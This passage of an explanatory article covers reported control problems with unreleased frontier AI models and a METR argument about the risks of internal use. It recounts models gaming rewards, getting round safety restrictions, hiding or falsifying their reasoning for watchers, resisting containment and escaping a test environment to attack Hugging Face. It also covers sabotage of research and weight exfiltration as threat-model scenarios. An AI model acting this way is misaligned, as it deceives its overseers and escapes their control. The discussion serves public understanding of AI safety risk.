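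The reasons they gave mainly concern control. As models become more capable, they find more ways to earn rewards in reinforcement learning without doing the task properly, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch this. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people watching. The sources also said some models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

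Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many employees share these views or check the tests behind them. But the sources have used models that almost nobody else has seen, and some of what they describe is consistent with public evidence. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra wrote out less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

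If the sources are right about control, their evidence supports stopping more than it supports internal use. A model that deceives its monitors would have more opportunity to do harm in the company's data centre than in a customer's chat window. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

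METR had warned about this in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that AI agents used inside a company could sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. Some of these dangers could arise during training, before any release test. METR compared developing such models to research on dangerous pathogens, where safety rules apply in the laboratory, before there is a product. It also objected to secrecy, because a company that develops a dangerous model without announcing it exposes the public to a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't accepted.

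A model that a company never released would still affect people outside the company. Mills reports that some people expect companies to keep their best models private and use them to develop products to sell, in fields such as business, science and mathematics. The public would then use software, discoveries and weaker models that a stronger model had helped produce, but would have no direct way to learn what the stronger model could do.
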